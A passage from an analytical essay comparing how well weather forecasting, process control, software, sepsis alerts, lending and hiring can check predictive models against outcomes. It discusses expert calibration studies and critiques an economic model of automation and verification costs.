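A drifting thermometer or a model that ignores the controls can pass every check against the next reading, so fast feedback is not enough even in a plant.

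Software also looks worse in this comparison because attackers search for inputs that break it, while nobody searches for the weather or raw material that will upset a reactor. Software that nobody attacks, such as a script that renames holiday photographs, might deserve as much confidence as a cooling plant. The comparison shows that speed can leave important errors undetected, but not how many of software's problems come from gaps in the tests and how many from people exploiting those gaps.

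Sepsis alerts are a clearer example that quick outcomes don't guarantee quick independent testing. A hospital knows within days how a patient fared, hundreds of times sooner than some lenders learn about a loan. But Epic's first sepsis model went on sale in 2018, and the first independent test appeared in 2021.

### Hiring and credit: how much is missing

Lenders and employers both wait a long time for outcomes and see them only for the people they select, but the share of applicants whose outcomes they don't see is very different. Suppose a lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants and an employer hires 2. If each tests a model that labels applicants good or bad, the model's accuracy across all applicants could lie anywhere in a range 40 percentage points wide for the lender and 98 points wide for the employer, because the width of the range equals the share of applicants without an outcome.

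Unlike employers, lenders also have an agreed definition of the outcome and credit bureau files on some of the people they refused.

Hiring differs from credit in both the number and the quality of its outcomes, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of number from the effect of quality. Pretrial release helps a little, because missed court dates are a clear outcome and judges differ in leniency, which let researchers estimate how a model would have done. An employer with one recruiter and no agreed measure of performance has neither advantage.

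When employers have no true outcome to check predictions against, they can still test whether a judge treats similar cases alike and different cases differently. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call these "silver standards" in *How generalizable is good judgment?* These tests are weaker than checking against outcomes, because hiring software that ranked people by the length of their CVs would do well on both.

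### Could predictability explain the differences?

Some outcomes are easier to predict than others, regardless of feedback. Larrick and Feiler treat feedback and predictability as separate conditions for expertise. Weather forecasters have both and political pundits have neither, so comparing them can't show which condition matters more.

Predictability also depends on how someone defines the task. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can estimate what a company's shares are worth today from its earnings, but can't reliably predict how the price will change. When an outcome is hard to predict, a model can't rank people as well, but its probabilities can still match how often the outcome occurs.

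The most direct test is *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013). It combines 31 studies in which people judged cases from clues, such as test scores or biopsy slides, and researchers compared the judgements with an outcome. It also examines how well a simple formula could predict the outcome from the same clues.

| Field | Correlation of people's judgements with the outcome | Correlation of the best formula with the outcome |
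|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Education | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Medicine | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The clues were about equally informative in all four fields, but people in some fields used them much better. In psychology, people mainly struggled to tell which clues mattered. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the differences between professions.

The evidence has weaknesses. Formulas usually look better on the cases that researchers used to fit them, and some groups were tiny: education had only four tasks. The researchers also excluded studies where participants received continuing feedback, so their results can't show that feedback explains the remaining gap.

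Predictability has a better-documented effect on calibration. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, summarise work by Koehler, Brenner and Griffin on judgements experts make in their jobs. Experts tended to give probabilities that were too high for rare outcomes and too low for common ones. Their probabilities were also too extreme when the outcome was hard to predict and not extreme enough when it was easy. The proposed reason is that people focus on the case in front of them and neglect how often such cases succeed and how well the evidence predicts the outcome.

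Åstebro and Koehler found the pattern at a Canadian centre where analysts assessed inventors' ideas for a fee. The analysts rated each idea on 37 features, and the researchers found out what became of 559 ideas. The ratings ranked the ideas well, but the chances of success they implied were too high and too extreme. Suppose one invention in ten reaches the market, and one in four of the most promising ones does. An analyst who gives one of the most promising ideas a 60% chance has ranked it correctly but told its inventor that success is more than twice as likely as it is.

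A statistical model trained on outcomes avoids this mistake at first, because its training data includes the success rate, but it can make a similar one in a new setting. Either way, correcting the probabilities requires outcome data.

Shanteau (1992) proposed in *Competence in experts* that experts' skill depends partly on the features of their task. He placed livestock judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers, college admissions officers and personnel selectors among those that perform poorly. The good performers mostly judge things, repeat the same task and get feedback, while the poor performers mostly judge human behaviour in cases that differ from one another.

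This fits much of the table, since predictions about storms and reactors do better than predictions about job applicants. Credit scoring fits less well, because lenders predict human behaviour yet can support their predicted average default rates with evidence. They can probably do so because they make the same prediction many thousands of times and count the results. Shanteau's list doesn't show which feature matters, because feedback, repetition and predictability tend to occur together in the professions on it.

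### Stakes, rules and who pays

High stakes don't reliably produce well-founded confidence. A wrong sepsis alert or hurricane forecast can lead to deaths, but the evidence for hurricane track forecasts is far better. High stakes don't seem to correct human judgement either. The analysts in Canada were trained professionals whose customers paid for accurate advice, and lawyers' incomes depend partly on choosing the right cases. Åstebro and Koehler also cite a study of 51 venture capitalists, who classified 17% to 40% of early-stage projects correctly on average, while a formula that weighted every clue equally classified 60% correctly.

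Regulation matters mainly because of what it requires people to record. European banks must issue reports that let outsiders test the banks' models, while New York City's audits of hiring software leave out job performance. Weather services publish their errors because their profession expects it, and they keep better records than most regulated industries.

A cleaner test of the effect of regulation may now be under way. In April 2026 American bank regulators said they would not criticise a bank for ignoring their guidance on checking models, while European banks must still report. In a few years researchers could compare the two groups, which have similar delays and outcomes but different rules, if American banks publish comparable figures, which few do now.

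Differences in who pays for errors explain more of the table. Lenders and chemical plants measure the errors that cost them money, while no one counts the good applicants whom lenders and employers turn away. But weather forecasters measure their errors even though they lose no money when a storm changes course, so bearing the cost can't be necessary for measurement. The effect of who pays is also hard to separate from the effect of missing outcomes, because the errors that cost a lender nothing are the same ones for which it has no records.

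### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February, build these considerations into an economic model. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it will limit how much of it is useful. Each task has two costs. In the simplified version, the cost to automate it is

cost to automate = i ÷ K

where i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the AI. The cost to verify the result is

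cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is the expert's wage, t the feedback delay and S the expert's experience. Firms automate a task when the first cost is below the wage. They can afford to check it when the second is below B, the most they will spend on checking. These two cut-offs create four zones.

| Zone | Automating it | Checking it | Where the six cases fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Routine process control, weather forecasts, tested software, default rates on approved loans |
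| Runaway risk | Cheap | Too expensive | Sepsis alerts, hiring software, most pretrial scores, refused borrowers, hidden software defects |
| Human artisan | Expensive | Affordable | None |
| Pure tacit | Expensive | Too expensive | None |

Catalini and colleagues don't place these cases themselves, and the placement here follows the evidence in the earlier table more than their formula, which gives a strange answer for loans. If an expert costs €80 an hour and has an experience factor of 100, checking a weather forecast after 24 hours costs 80 × 24 ÷ 100, or about €19. Checking a loan after a year costs about €7,000. No bank would spend that on a small loan, so the formula would put consumer lending in the runaway risk zone.

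The argument for linking cost to delay is that the expert is responsible for any undetected error throughout the wait. This is reasonable for a venture capitalist with ten investments. But a bank with 50,000 loans waits for all of them at once, and a computer then counts the defaults for almost nothing. The formula describes the cost of carrying an uncertain bet better than the cost of finding out how good a model is.

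It also assumes that a prediction is easy to check when the outcome arrives early, which is wrong for sepsis. The outcome arrives within days, so the delay t is small, but treatment may have changed that outcome, and an accurate check requires a randomised trial or a silent test. Hiring fits better, because the employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so t is infinite and the prediction can't be checked.

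### Assumptions and things to measure

Several of the paper's results follow from how Catalini and colleagues set up the equations. They divide the cost to automate by K, so every task becomes cheap to automate once K is large enough. They make the cost to verify depend on human experience, so checking can't speed up in the same way. They conclude that the gap between the two will widen, but they haven't estimated it from data. They also count only verified AI work as productive, which is a strong simplification because an unchecked forecast can be good.

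They acknowledge that having AI check the work of other AI is one way out, but warn that the two may share the same blind spots. In their equations, this makes AI systems drift away from what people want much faster, at a rate they assume. A software company could measure the effect by giving two models the same programs with known defects, one to write tests and one to review the code, and counting how many defects both miss. If each misses 10% independently, both will miss about 1%. If both miss 8%, the second model catches few of the defects the first one missed.

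Other parts of the model can also be measured. Firms could record how long they wait for outcomes, what they pay expert checkers, and how much of their AI's output nobody checks. Wage data could test the claim that very experienced checkers' pay rises faster than their efficiency. If doubling experience multiplies the wage by 2.8, each check costs 40% more even though it takes half the time. The paper also predicts that firms will stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts. Employment figures can show whether firms hire fewer juniors, but it would take years to see whether the next generation is worse at checking.

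B, the checking budget, may be the most useful part for comparing industries because law and money affect it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to spend more on checking when they are liable for failures. The six cases suggest that liability is not always enough. Making an employer liable for wrongly rejecting good applicants would give it a reason to look for them, but it still wouldn't know how the people it rejected would have performed.

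### What six cases can't settle

Six cases are too few to rank the causes. Treating each of the first five columns of the table as a yes or no gives 32 possible combinations, and six industries cover at most six of them. The columns are also correlated. Outcomes tend to be quick, complete, clear and visible to operators when instruments take the readings, but slow, partial and disputed when the predictions are about people. No case here combines slow feedback with ideal conditions in every other column, though life insurance comes close. One good example of that combination would be more useful than several more cases like the existing ones.

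The six industries have also all used predictions on a large scale, which is why two of the four zones are empty. The cases leave out firms that tried a model and dropped it, or never found one worth trying. An industry where predictions could not be checked from the beginning might have left nothing to study.

Comparisons within one industry avoid some of this. A plant's temperature readings and laboratory tests involve the same owner, operators and rules, but the readings arrive in minutes and the test results in hours. Similarly, approved and refused borrowers deal with the same bank. The comparisons are imperfect, since a chemical's purity may be harder to predict than its temperature, but they keep regulation and many of the consequences of errors constant.

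The table is also partly circular. Confidence counts as well founded only if evidence supports it, and most of that evidence consists of outcomes, so an industry without outcome data gets a poor entry by definition, whether its predictions are excellent or useless.
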